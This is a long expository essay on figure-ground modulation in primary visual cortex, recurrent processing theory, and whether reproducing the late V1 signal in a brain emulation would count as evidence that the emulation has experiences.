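# Figure-ground modulation and late V1 activity as tests of experience in brain emulations

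## The late response to figures in visual cortex, and what a brain emulation is

Figure-ground modulation (FGM) is a difference in how strongly a neuron in the visual cortex fires, depending on whether what it responds to belongs to a figure or to the background. Most of the research concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. Just after a picture appears, the neuron's firing depends mainly on what lies in that patch, such as the tilt of a line or the direction of moving dots. About a tenth of a second after the picture appears, the neuron begins to fire more if the line is part of a figure than if an identical line is part of the background.

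Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, has spent much of his career studying this late response and the conditions that abolish it, and has based a theory of consciousness partly on the results. If the theory is right, the late response is a sign that an animal or person is having a visual experience. It would then be natural to look for the same sign in a brain emulation, a computer model that copies the workings of a particular brain, because it is uncertain whether an emulation has experiences.

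### The texture display

Many of the experiments use the same kind of picture. Short line segments fill the screen, all tilted one way except inside a square region, where they have the opposite tilt. Only the tilt sets the square apart. It has no outline and the same brightness as the rest of the picture, yet a viewer immediately sees it as a surface lying on top of a textured background.

A V1 receptive field is typically about one degree of visual angle across, roughly half the width of a thumb at arm's length, so it covers only a few segments. The experimenter places the square either over the receptive field or away from it, and swaps the two tilts between conditions so that the receptive field always contains the same segments. For example, the receptive field might contain left-tilted segments that belong to the square in one condition and to the background in the other. A neuron that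 responded only to the contents of its receptive field would respond identically in both conditions. Any difference must start with segments outside the receptive field and reach the neuron through other neurons.

Lamme (1995), in *The Neurophysiology of Figure-Ground Segregation in Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from V1 in awake macaque monkeys while they looked at displays of this kind. Some displays were made of line segments. Others were made of moving dots, with the dots in the square moving in a different direction from those in the background. The monkeys had learned to make an eye movement to the square, which showed that they had found it. Almost every cell fired significantly more to texture in the figure than to the same texture in the background. The extra firing began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the cell started responding, and its strength did not depend on how selective the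 cell was for orientation or direction, or on the size of its receptive field.

Lamme concluded in 1995 that lateral inhibition and edge detection could not fully explain this result. Texture around a receptive field dampens the response to whatever is inside it, and *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity*, a study of neurons in human visual cortex, describes stronger damping when the surrounding texture has the same orientation as the centre. A segment inside a small square has neighbours of the opposite tilt not far away, so it could escape some of the damping and evoke more firing even if nothing in the brain treats the square as a figure. But a background segment right beside the border also has such neighbours, so this effect should appear to some degree on both sides. In the same paper, Lamme measured responses with the receptive field at a series of positions relative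 to the border, and found the enhancement across the whole square but not outside it, even close to the edge.

The following year, Zipser, Lamme and Schiller (1996) tested more cues in *Contextual modulation in primary visual cortex*. They recorded from four awake macaques and again kept the texture in the receptive field the same on all trials. The square could now differ from its surroundings in orientation, colour, luminance or binocular disparity, the small mismatch between the two eyes' images that the brain uses to work out depth. All of these cues produced robust modulation. The effect had a spatial extent of about 8 to 10 degrees, many times the width of a receptive field.

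Two of their displays bear more directly on seeing. In one, a patch of texture covered the receptive field and a band of texture surrounded it. The patch looked like a square floating in front of the band when disparity placed the band behind it, and like background seen through a window when disparity placed the band in front. The border lay in the same place both times, but the neurons fired more when the patch looked like a figure. In the other display, the experimenters showed the two eyes pictures with opposite tilts. Each picture contained a square, but together they made a texture of small crosses in which no square was visible, and the modulation was absent.

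So the signal correlates with how the whole scene looks and cannot be predicted from the local image alone. But a brain might work out which surface is in front without experiencing it, and the depth display alone cannot show whether the signal reflects that computation or the experience.

### The response of one neuron over time

The picture does not affect the V1 neuron's firing for about 40 milliseconds after it appears. The neuron then fires a burst that reflects the orientation of the segments. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, the response begins to reflect the boundary of the square at around 80 milliseconds, and begins to distinguish the square's surface from the background at around 120 milliseconds. Firing therefore rises earlier in a neuron whose receptive field lies near the edge than in one whose receptive field lies at the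 centre, as if the enhancement were filling the square in from its borders.

The measured times vary around these round numbers. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026) gives about 50 milliseconds as the typical latency of V1. If the first response comes at 40 or 50 milliseconds and the figure signal follows Lamme's 30 to 40 milliseconds later, the figure signal starts 70 to 90 milliseconds after the picture appears. Zipser and colleagues measured 80 to 100. "About 100 milliseconds" is a fair summary for monkeys, but it is not a sharp threshold.

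Attention affects the response later still, at about 200 milliseconds. In *The role of attention in figure-ground segregation in areas V1 and V4*, monkeys either made an eye movement to a textured figure or ignored it. Attention had little effect on the early response to the figure's boundary but strengthened the later filling-in of its surface. Late firing in V1 can therefore contain a figure signal and an attention signal at the same time, and averaging over a long window will mix them.

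"Late V1 activity" is also a broader term than FGM, covering all activity after the first burst, from roughly 100 milliseconds in monkeys. Biswas and Coen-Cagli point out that even when the picture is still, firing falls from its early peak over hundreds of milliseconds, and its variability from trial to trial also falls. A neuron can show this decline with or without a figure on the screen.

### Putting a number on it

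Let F be a neuron's average firing rate when its receptive field lies in the figure, and G its rate when the same texture belongs to the background, both taken over the same stretch of time. The simplest measure of FGM is the difference, F − G. To compare neurons that fire at very different rates, one can divide by the sum:

FGM index = (F − G) / (F + G)

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when figure and background evoke the same response, and negative when the background evokes the larger one.

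In an invented example, a neuron fires at 90 spikes per second in both conditions between 40 and 80 milliseconds, so its index is 0. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds it fires at 45 spikes per second for the figure and 30 for the background. The difference is 15 and the index is 15/75, or 0.2. A quieter neuron that fires at 15 and 10 has a difference of only 5, but its index is also 0.2, because in both neurons the figure evokes 1.5 times as much firing as the background. A model could therefore match a real neuron's index even if its firing rates were wrong by a factor of three, so comparing them requires both the difference and the index.

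In people, these responses are usually measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is coarser. It tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons. Olsson, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing figure-ground response modulation in human visual cortex*, showed 27 participants textured figures for 250 milliseconds and subtracted the response without a figure from the response with one. Across V1 and the next two areas, V2 and V3, roughly half of the voxels that responded at the figures' locations gave a larger response when the figure was present, and the other half gave a smaller one. This seems to conflict with Lamme's "almost every cell". Part of the reason may be that a voxel pools cells whose receptive fields lie inside the figure with cells whose receptive fields lie around it. Blood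 flow is also too slow to separate the first burst of firing from what comes after. Still, the human result means that "more firing for figures" is too simple a target for a model of the whole area.

### Three kinds of connection

Signals can reach a V1 neuron through feedforward, horizontal and feedback connections. Feedforward connections carry signals from the eye, through a relay in the thalamus, to V1 and on to higher visual areas, whose neurons have larger receptive fields. The first passage of activity along this route is called the feedforward sweep. Horizontal connections link neurons within one area, so a V1 neuron receives signals from other V1 neurons with neighbouring receptive fields. Feedback connections run from higher areas to lower ones. Recurrent processing is the exchange of signals in loops, over horizontal or feedback connections, after the feedforward sweep.

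Either kind of loop could in principle make a neuron's response depend on what surrounds its patch, and the delay does not show which one does. Feedback fibres conduct about as fast as feedforward ones, while horizontal fibres are about ten times slower, so a late signal could have travelled a long way over feedback fibres or a short way over horizontal ones. Zipser and colleagues said only that the latency they measured left time for feedback from higher areas. Experiments that damage or silence those areas give stronger evidence.

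### Masking and magnetic stimulation

Backward masking is one of two ways of interfering with vision that recur in this research. The experimenter shows a picture briefly and follows it with a second one, the mask. If the mask comes soon enough, the viewer does not see the first picture. The time from the onset of the picture to the onset of the mask is called the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA). At an SOA of 50 milliseconds, the mask appears when the first V1 responses to the picture have barely begun.

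Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held against the head to send a brief magnetic pulse through the skull, which disturbs activity in the cortex underneath. Here, SOA means the time from the onset of the picture to the pulse. In *Two critical periods in early visual cortex during figure–ground segregation*, Wokke, Sligte and colleagues (2012) applied pulses over V1 and V2 at various times after showing figures that let them separate border detection from surface segregation.

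Both methods are attractive because their timing may let researchers disrupt the activity that follows the feedforward sweep while leaving the sweep itself largely intact. Researchers can then test whether seeing is lost too.

### Recurrent processing theory

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) is Lamme's claim that loops of activity within sensory cortex make perception conscious. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by proponents of five theories, including Lamme's account of what happens after a picture appears. For about the first 100 milliseconds, the feedforward sweep extracts features such as colour, motion and orientation. Lamme considers this sweep unconscious, even if it goes on to reach the frontal areas that prepare actions. Meanwhile, higher visual areas begin to send signals back to lower ones, the features start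 to affect one another, and the brain groups them into surfaces and objects. Lamme thinks conscious seeing begins at this stage. If the loops go on to include frontal cortex, the viewer can also attend to the picture, remember it and say what it was. The same paper lists contextual modulation in early visual cortex, which includes FGM, among the signs of recurrent processing, along with the effects of masking and TMS. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, uses the textured square as a central example. He says that visual cortex registers the tilt of the segments even when masking hides the square, but the neural signal for figure and background is present only when the square is visible.

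The theory relies on the distinction between phenomenal experience and access that the philosopher Ned Block drew in the 1990s. Phenomenal experience is what it is like to see the square, and access is the availability of the information for report, memory and the control of action. The two normally occur together, so a person who sees a square can say so. Lamme ties phenomenal experience to loops within visual cortex and access to the wider loops, so on this theory someone could have an experience and be unable to report it. Others, including supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, reject the separation. On the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network that includes frontal and parietal cortex amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain. Its supporters would call activity confined to visual cortex preconscious at most.

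This disagreement is one reason to care about signatures of experience. A signature is a measurable pattern of activity, or the loss of that pattern under a given disturbance, that researchers take to indicate experience. A person who says "I saw a square" shows access to what they saw. If RPT is correct, late activity in V1 could show experience even when there is no report, or when there is reason to distrust the report.

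### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to copy a particular brain's causal workings in enough detail to reproduce its activity and behaviour. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the idea at length in 2008. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes how to build one. Structural data show which neurons connect to which. Recordings from living tissue supply what the wiring diagram leaves out, chiefly how each neuron responds to its inputs. Modellers then tune the remaining parameters until the model reproduces the firing rates, spike timing and responses to perturbation that experimenters observed.

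Designers build a task-trained model by choosing a network and adjusting its connections until it does a job well, such as separating figures from backgrounds. Its internal workings may or may not resemble a brain's. Other models start from a theory of what vision is for. Biswas and Coen-Cagli built one that alternates between estimating the features in an image and estimating which features belong together. They fitted none of its parameters to neural data, yet its simulated neurons show an early peak in firing and then a decline, much as V1 neurons do. An emulation is supposed to resemble the brain because it copies the brain's causal processes, whereas these models can produce a similar time course without copying them.

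In an emulation that included the visual system, most of the experiments above would have a counterpart.

| In an animal or person | In an emulation |
|---|---|
| Record spikes from V1 neurons during the texture display | Give the emulated eyes the same display, read out the matching model neurons and compute the same index |
| Record fMRI, or electrical activity at the scalp | Add up the activity of many model neurons and simulate the blood flow or scalp signal it would cause |
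| Show a mask at a chosen SOA | Show the same mask at the same SOA |
| Apply a TMS pulse to early visual cortex | Simulate the current that the pulse induces in those neurons |
| Damage or silence a higher visual area | Switch off the matching part of the model |
| Ask for an eye movement or a spoken report | Read the output of the emulated motor system |

The mask is the easiest disturbance to copy, since it is only another picture. TMS is harder, because the modellers must first know what the pulse does to real neurons. Mice may be a convenient place to start. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse* reports that mice can detect textured figures and that their V1 neurons fire more to figures than to backgrounds. Experimenters also have far better tools for dissecting neural circuits in mice than in monkeys.

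In the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, however, modellers use the same recordings first to fit the model's parameters and then to benchmark the finished model. If those recordings included responses to textured figures, a late figure signal in the emulation might show little more than that the fitting worked.

Suppose an emulation's V1 neurons nevertheless respond to the segments at 40 milliseconds and to the figure at 100, and a mask or a simulated pulse abolishes the late signal at the same SOAs as in the brain it copies. Is that evidence that the emulation experiences the square, or only that its activity follows the same time course as the brain's?

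## Three answers to what a match in an emulation would show

Nobody has run this test, so any answer has to draw on what researchers believe about brains and computers. Some would take the match as evidence that the emulation experiences the square. Others would say the emulation separates figure from background as a brain does, but that a brain can do this without experiencing the figure. Still others would say that reproducing the timing and strength of a brain's activity on a computer gives no reason to think the computer experiences anything.

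These answers differ because of two disagreements, one about brains and one about computers. A person's view on one does not settle their view on the other. "Evidence" here means something that makes experience more probable but falls well short of proving it.

### A match is evidence of experience

The case for this answer begins with Lamme's account of the brain and adds a step from brains to computers:

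1. When a person or animal fails to see a figure, neurons still detect its features, but the recurrent integration that produces FGM is missing.
2. Recurrent integration in visual cortex is enough for experience, even if the viewer cannot report the experience.
3. It is enough because of the function it performs, and a computer can perform the same function.
4. An emulation that shows the late signal, and loses it under the same masks and pulses as the brain, probably performs that function.

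So a match is evidence that the emulation experiences the square.

Workspace theorists reject premise 2, as do higher-order theorists, who think a perception becomes conscious only when a further process in the brain represents or monitors it. The philosopher John Searle rejected premise 3, and so do supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies experience with a system's physical structure of causes and effects. Ned Block doubts it. People who accept the other three premises can still dispute premise 4, because a system might produce the signal in a much simpler way.

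Lamme supports premise 1 with several kinds of experiment, including masking and anaesthesia. In anaesthetised monkeys, V1 neurons still distinguish orientations and directions of motion, but FGM disappears. An area that responds to faces still distinguishes them from other images when the viewer cannot see the face, so sophisticated processing can also occur without experience. Lamme therefore focuses on how far signals travel between neurons, and for how long. For a V1 neuron's firing to reflect whether its segment belongs to the square, information has to cross about 20 millimetres of visual cortex.

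Premise 2 is harder to support, because we usually find out whether people have had an experience by asking them. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme used split-brain patients to argue that asking is not always good enough. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains. A patient who looks at an object on the left will say that they see nothing, because the half of the brain that controls speech receives no information about it. Yet many can draw the object with the left hand. They did not see it if speech is the test, but perhaps did if drawing is, and their behaviour does not show which test to use.

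Researchers have not interpreted behaviour consistently either. They call it unconscious when patients with some kinds of brain damage pick up or point to objects they say they cannot see, yet when patients with a different kind of damage fail to look at or handle objects on one side, they conclude that the objects never reached consciousness. Lamme proposes trusting reports in clear cases, such as when a person describes a plainly visible object, and giving neural evidence equal weight in disputed ones.

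He then has to say which neural evidence. His argument compares four kinds of processing, which Mudrik and colleagues set out on two axes:

| | Feedforward sweep only | Recurrent processing |
|---|---|---|
| Within visual cortex | Unconscious detection of features | Experience without report, according to Lamme |
| Reaching frontal cortex | Unconscious influence on actions | Experience that the viewer can report |

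All sides agree that experience occurs when recurrent processing reaches frontal cortex. Masking experiments suggest that a feedforward sweep can also reach frontal cortex, and even affect the control of actions, without experience. Because the two cases differ in recurrence, Lamme concludes that experience depends on recurrence, and that recurrence within visual cortex should therefore be enough.

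The comparison shows that frontal activity alone is not enough for experience. But experience might need both recurrence and frontal cortex, in which case recurrence within visual cortex alone would not produce it. Lamme has other reasons for singling out recurrence. Loops keep connected neurons active at the same time, which is when synapses strengthen, so recurrent processing can change the brain in a way that a feedforward sweep does not. He sees no reason why frontal neurons should be special. He also points out that an illusion persists after the viewer learns that it is one, which he thinks would be surprising if experience arose where perception mixes with thought.

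These considerations make premise 2 plausible, but it is hard to see what would confirm it. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* objects that, in Lamme's model, the only sign of an unreported experience is the recurrent processing itself. Lamme replies that science often overrides appearances. For example, zoologists class dolphins as mammals and chemists class sodium as a metal because these classifications explain more. He expects a neural definition of consciousness to be similarly useful, for instance by predicting that people learn about the colour they experience rather than the wavelength that reaches the eye, even when they cannot report what they have learned. He says that he is defending the approach, and that his own definition may turn out to be wrong.

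### From brains to computers

Lamme hopes that neural measures will help with coma patients, people under anaesthesia and animals, none of whom can report their experiences. The argument needs premise 3 because an emulation, unlike these subjects, has no neurons.

In Mudrik and colleagues, Lamme commits his theory to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. He adds that recurrent interactions happen to perform the relevant functions in most brains. On this reading, these interactions matter because they group features, separate figures from backgrounds and combine the results into one percept, so any system that did the same would qualify as conscious.

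Lamme explicitly endorses functionalism in general, but attributing experience to an emulation requires the slightly stronger view that running the right computation is enough, which is computational functionalism. A functionalist could instead think that the relevant functions include physical interactions that software only describes.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the computational version as a working assumption in 2023, when they listed indicators of consciousness in AI systems. Two of the indicators come from RPT. One is algorithmic recurrence in the modules that process input, meaning roughly that the system applies the same operation repeatedly to its own results. The other is that these modules produce organised, integrated representations of what is in front of the system. An emulation of visual cortex would have algorithmic recurrence because it copies the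 loops, so there would be no need to measure FGM to confirm this. FGM would be more useful as a sign of organised representation, because it shows that the system treats separate segments as parts of one surface.

The 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, uses such indicators to adjust how confident one should be that a system is conscious. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out, the adjustment depends on the working assumption. Many people do not share that assumption.

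The best-known argument for the assumption is David Chalmers's 1995 thought experiment about gradual replacement. A version for vision might begin with a woman looking at the textured square. Surgeons replace one of her V1 neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs at the same times for any input. They then replace her other neurons one by one until her whole brain consists of chips. Because each chip does what its neuron did, the remaining neurons are unaffected and she behaves exactly as before. At every stage she says that she sees the square.

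If chips cannot support experience, hers must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. It could have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have made the difference between normal experience and none. Or it could have faded, so that at some stage she had only the faintest experience of the square while thinking clearly and sincerely describing a vivid one. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that her experience would most likely have stayed the same throughout.

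An emulation may be a program on an ordinary computer rather than a set of chips in a head. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference, because when the program runs, voltages in the computer's circuits affect one another in a pattern that mirrors how the neurons interact.

Even if Chalmers's argument works, it gives limited support to premise 4. It concerns a copy that reproduces each neuron's behaviour exactly, and a match in FGM is weak evidence of that, since a model can have the right FGM index and the wrong firing rates. The argument is also in some tension with RPT. It relies on how strange it would be for a clear-headed person to be badly wrong about her own experience, but Lamme thinks that people who deny having seen an object outside their focus of attention may well have experienced it. Chalmers's patient would be claiming too much experience, whereas Lamme's viewers claim too little.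 Still, a supporter of RPT who sets reports aside for brains needs to explain relying on them for chips.

Lamme himself has doubts about how far the theory extends. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), he asked whether theories like his need further ingredients that would put a lower bound on which "beings or devices" have experiences. He worried that loops are too easy to find. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, Lamme observes that two neurons connected in both directions already have recurrent processing, and that a third is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence. He also accepts that loops exist in the spinal cord and in the brains of deeply unconscious people. RPT therefore still needs an account of what kind of recurrence matters, and how much. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness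 Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) likewise count recurrent processing theories among those that do not yet have clear necessary and sufficient conditions.

FGM partly answers this worry, because two neurons could not separate a textured square from its background. But nobody has identified what makes recurrence conscious, so we can't check whether an emulation has that ingredient. For example, on a version of RPT in which recurrence matters because it changes synapses, an emulation with fixed synapses would lack the necessary ingredient, even though it might show normal FGM for as long as anyone tested it.

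Lamme has also dropped his original claim that experience requires feedback to reach V1. Loops among higher visual areas might be enough. If he is right, an emulation without the late V1 signal could still have experiences.

### A match shows how the emulation organises scenes

Workspace and higher-order theorists can accept nearly everything Lamme says about how FGM arises and still deny that it is a signature of experience. Their argument runs:

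1. A perception becomes conscious only if the brain does something further with it, such as broadcasting it widely or monitoring it.
2. Visual cortex can separate a figure from its background without this further step.
3. The late V1 signal, and its loss under masking, reflect that separation.

So the signal is not experience even in a brain, and a match shows only that the emulation organises scenes as brains do.

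Lamme and supporters of IIT reject premise 1. Premise 2 is less contentious. Lamme himself argues that figure-ground organisation does not critically depend on attention, and according to the workspace theory, a perception cannot become conscious without attention.

Stanislas Dehaene argues for the workspace theory in Mudrik and colleagues. Information enters the workspace through what he calls ignition, a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity, and the workspace then holds it for 100 to 200 milliseconds or more. Activity stays unconscious if it is too weak or brief to cause ignition, or if the person is attending to something else. A V1 neuron could therefore signal that its segment belongs to a square without the square entering the workspace. Dehaene cites recordings from monkeys in which visual areas responded strongly to a faint dot whether or not the animals reported it, but prefrontal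 neurons ignited only when the animals reported the dot.

Lamme objects that the workspace theory does not explain the unity of experience, since perceptual organisation turns separate colours, edges and surfaces into a single scene. Dehaene answers that a theory of consciousness has to explain why some perceptual organisation is conscious and some is not, but does not have to explain perceptual organisation itself. This seems logically right, although it helps Dehaene only if some perceptual organisation is unconscious, which is the point in dispute.

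Higher-order theorists start by distinguishing sensitivity to something from experience of it. Stephen Fleming's examples in Mudrik and colleagues include cameras and thermometers, which respond to the world but which no one thinks are conscious. Visual cortex might likewise represent a square, and even guide an eye movement with that representation, without any experience. On Fleming's view, experience also requires a process that tracks how reliable the visual representation is, so that the brain can treat it as reality rather than noise.

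Higher-order theorists disagree about what this extra process contributes. Some think visual cortex supplies the content of an experience and the monitoring process makes it conscious. If so, FGM in an emulation could indicate what the emulation experiences, provided it experiences anything. Others think the higher-order state determines the whole experience, including its content. The late V1 signal could then differ from what the person sees, so a match in V1 would be a poor guide even to content.

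Fleming also raises a problem that applies to masking. A mask that abolishes FGM usually also stops the viewer from finding the figure. The late signal might therefore be necessary for doing the task, while experience disappears for some other reason. To separate performance from experience, experimenters need conditions in which people perform equally well but experience different things.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Predictions of First-Order and Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2025) describes an attempt to do this, in which supporters of RPT and of two higher-order theories designed experiments together. One experiment examined whether people experience more at the edge of vision than signals in their visual cortex can account for. Block, one of the project's leaders, says they do. Its director, Biyu Jade He, described the early behavioural results as weak support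 for higher-order theory and expected brain imaging to provide stronger evidence.

One can also reach the same conclusion without adopting either theory. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010), a reply to Lamme, agrees with him that attention and consciousness are separate but doubts his claims about recurrence. People may consciously perceive the gist of a scene through feedforward processing alone, and experimenters have found recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects that people could not see. If both points hold, recurrence is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, and it matters much less whether an emulation has it.

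None of this counts against the emulation being conscious. The workspace theory and higher-order theories are functionalist, and Dehaene says that even a phone would be conscious if its apps could flexibly share information in pursuit of a goal. He would presumably test a whole-brain emulation for ignition, and Fleming would presumably look for activity that tracks the reliability of its visual signals. They would learn from FGM that the visual part of the emulation worked. They might also become slightly more confident in the rest, since a team that copied V1 well may have copied frontal cortex well too.

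Lamme quotes some workspace theorists as conceding that science may be unable to establish whether the states they call preconscious involve experience. If it can't, this argument has the same weakness as Lamme's, because premise 1 is partly a choice about how to use the word "conscious". Lamme said in the debate that the disagreement comes close to a matter of taste. Kozuch, in *A new low*, accepts that the local recurrence theory has lost popularity to workspace and higher-order theories, partly because of evidence against it, but points out that those theories now face challenges of their own.

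### A match shows only matched dynamics

The remaining answer does not depend on what FGM means in a brain. Someone could agree with Lamme that recurrent processing in visual cortex is experience and still think that an emulation has none:

1. An emulation on an ordinary computer reproduces how a brain's activity changes over time, but the computer works very differently as a physical object.
2. Experience depends on how a system works physically, and the pattern of activity alone does not guarantee it.
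3. FGM, masking and simulated magnetic pulses test only the pattern of activity.

So a match shows that the emulation has the brain's dynamics, and nothing more.

Functionalists reject premise 2, at least if "how a system works physically" means anything beyond the roles its parts play. Searle, IIT and Block each give a different reason to accept the premise.

Searle argued in 1980 that there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to produce experience, since a simulated fire burns nothing down and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He thought that brains cause consciousness through particular biological powers, and that running a program does not give a computer those powers. In the emulation, a number representing a neuron's firing rate rises from 30 to 45 when the segment belongs to the square, but no neuron fires.

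Functionalists reply that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A program that simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures does add them up, and a simulated chess player does play chess. Searle's rainstorm example shows that simulation is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't show whether experience is more like getting wet or more like adding. Both Searle and the functionalists need a separate argument for their view of experience, and gradual replacement is meant to be the functionalists' argument.

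Chandaria and colleagues offer a way to state the disagreement more precisely. They assume that experience depends on how a system is organised and ask which level of detail is critical. Their five levels are the system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its workings as an organism, and its relations with its environment. People who think computation is the critical level will say that an accurate emulation has everything experience requires, while those who think the critical level is deeper will say that an emulation can match the brain's computations and still lack something necessary.

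IIT puts the critical level in physical causal structure. Its supporters start with properties they believe every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and look for physical systems with corresponding properties. In their view, experience depends on how each part of a system can affect the others and be affected by them. They call the amount of irreducible structure of this kind Φ (phi). In visual cortex, neurons affect one another directly, through loops. In an ordinary computer, a small number of processors fetch numbers, update them and store them again, and the circuits are wired the same way whether the program is a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. Tononi and Koch (2015) conclude in *Consciousness* that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain.

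Supporters of IIT agree with Lamme that activity in the back of the brain can be enough for experience, and Lamme cited an early version of IIT in 2006 as a theoretical reason to focus on recurrence. They disagree with him about FGM, which measures a difference in activity. According to IIT, changing the connections between neurons can alter an experience even if activity stays almost the same, and inactive neurons can contribute too. So a perfect match in late V1 activity would not guarantee the same experience, even between two brains.

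A functionalist can point to an odd consequence of this view. Suppose engineers run the same emulation on an ordinary computer and on a machine whose chips have the physical wiring of a brain. Both versions show the same FGM, lose it under the same masks and say they see the square. IIT could imply that only the brain-like machine has an experience, but this difference would not affect anything either version did or said, including what it said about its own experience. Supporters of IIT accept this because they don't think experience depends on what a system does. Their claim is also hard to check, since nobody can calculate Φ exactly for anything as large as a brain.

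Block is more cautious. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which he discussed on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he asks whether the biology that carries out the brain's computations might matter as well as the computations. He distinguishes a role from its realizer. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when hit. Its realizer is the physical structure that makes a thing break, which differs between a wine glass and a dry biscuit. Computational functionalists assume that experience depends on the role, whatever realizes it. But every creature that people confidently regard as conscious has both the roles and the biological realizers, so observing them cannot show which one matters.

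In V1, the role would include firing more for figures after about 100 milliseconds, and the realizer would include the ions, neurotransmitters and receptors that make this happen. RPT suggests NMDA receptors, which help synapses to strengthen, as a candidate. Lamme thinks recurrent processing may selectively activate them. An emulation might reproduce the late signal without representing these receptors.

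A functionalist would reply by asking why the receptors would matter. If they matter because of something they do, such as prolonging activity or strengthening synapses, modellers can add that to the emulation. If they matter for a reason unrelated to what they do, replacing them with perfect substitutes would take away a person's experience without the person noticing, as with Chalmers's patient. This reply works less clearly against Anil Seth's related position in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on properties of living systems, such as the way they regulate their bodies to stay alive. A computer that models this regulation is not thereby keeping itself alive. In Mudrik and colleagues, Seth says the idea that only living things are conscious is not yet testable.

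### What divides the three answers

One dispute is about where the late signal comes from. Lamme's argument requires it to come from recurrent processing, but he acknowledges two other possible sources. Slow arousal signals from below the cortex could change a V1 neuron's firing after a delay, and so could two feedforward pathways that run at different speeds. If either explained FGM, then FGM would not be a marker of recurrence in a brain, and finding it in an emulation would be little evidence that the emulation had the processing RPT requires. Lamme relies on lesion experiments in monkeys to rule out these alternatives.

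If experimenters held attention, performance and report constant and FGM still rose and fell with what people experienced, workspace and higher-order theorists would find it harder to treat FGM as mere organisation. If FGM instead followed attention or performance, premise 2 of the case for experience would lose much of its support. But any such experiment needs a way to tell what people experienced, and Lamme does not treat report as decisive.

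It also matters how simple a system can be and still produce the signal. A small network that nobody considers conscious might fire more for figures at about the right time, and stop doing so when a mask follows. Even a convinced supporter of RPT would then have reason to doubt premise 4. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018), in *The Unfolding Argument*, go further and argue that recurrent processing cannot explain consciousness at all. An emulation has an advantage over a small network because it would produce the signal by copying the brain's own mechanism, but this helps only if someone has checked the mechanism as well as the signal.

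Finally, people disagree about what carries over from brains to emulations, and recordings from brains cannot settle this by themselves. The disagreement is partly the philosophical one between Chalmers and his opponents, and partly due to the kind of evidence behind RPT. In the database of experiments that Mudrik and colleagues consulted, 97% of the work on RPT concerned which things a viewer is conscious of, rather than whether the viewer is conscious at all. In a masking experiment on an awake monkey, researchers compare a figure that the monkey sees with one that it does not. They assume that the monkey can see, but the same assumption is in doubt for an emulation. Kozuch describes local recurrence as sufficient for visual consciousness only if certain background conditions hold. An awake monkey presumably meets them, but nobody can tell whether an emulation does without knowing what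 they are.

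## Whether the late V1 signal depends on feedback

The lesion experiments on which Lamme relies test whether FGM in V1 depends on feedback from higher visual areas. If it does, it should disappear when those areas are gone, but it should survive if it comes from arousal signals from below the cortex or from connections inside V1. One part of the signal disappeared and another survived, and many of the later results are easier to understand if the two parts have different sources.

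### Removing the cortex around V1

*Feedforward, horizontal, and feedback processing in the visual cortex* (Lamme, Supèr and Spekreijse, 1998) and *Altered figure-ground perception in monkeys with an extra-striate lesion* (Supèr and Lamme, 2007) describe monkeys missing much of the belt of visual cortex surrounding V1 and V2. The lesion, made by suction, spared V1 and V2 but covered all or part of ten other areas, including V4, which helps to analyse shape and texture, and MT, which specialises in motion.

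Before the lesion, the enhancement spread inward from the square's border to fill it, as usual. After the lesion, V1 neurons kept their selectivity for line orientation, and those near the border still fired more, but the enhancement at the centre disappeared completely.

This is good evidence against the two alternatives Lamme acknowledges, arousal signals and a second, slower feedforward pathway. Both should have survived the loss of V4 and MT, and neither explains why the centre of the square lost its enhancement while the edge kept it.

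A lesion, however, removes everything else the missing areas did along with their feedback to V1. It is also permanent, and the remaining tissue has time to adapt. The result does not show which of the ten areas mattered, or when. It also does not show that the edge signal needs no feedback, because V2 was still there. The edge signal could come from horizontal connections within V1 or from a loop between V1 and V2.

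The monkeys' behaviour after the lesion is harder to interpret. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* reports that the lesion impaired figure-ground perception, but that the animals could still detect textured figures. It concludes that the brain can segment a figure without feedback from the missing areas and without becoming aware of it. But a monkey could find the square by its edges alone, which V1 still signalled. Detecting a figure is therefore weak evidence that the brain has separated the whole surface from its background, and little evidence for or against awareness. Damage to V4 alone has a narrower effect. It impairs monkeys' ability to discriminate contours that differ from their surroundings only in texture, but has much less effect when the difference is in colour, brightness or motion.

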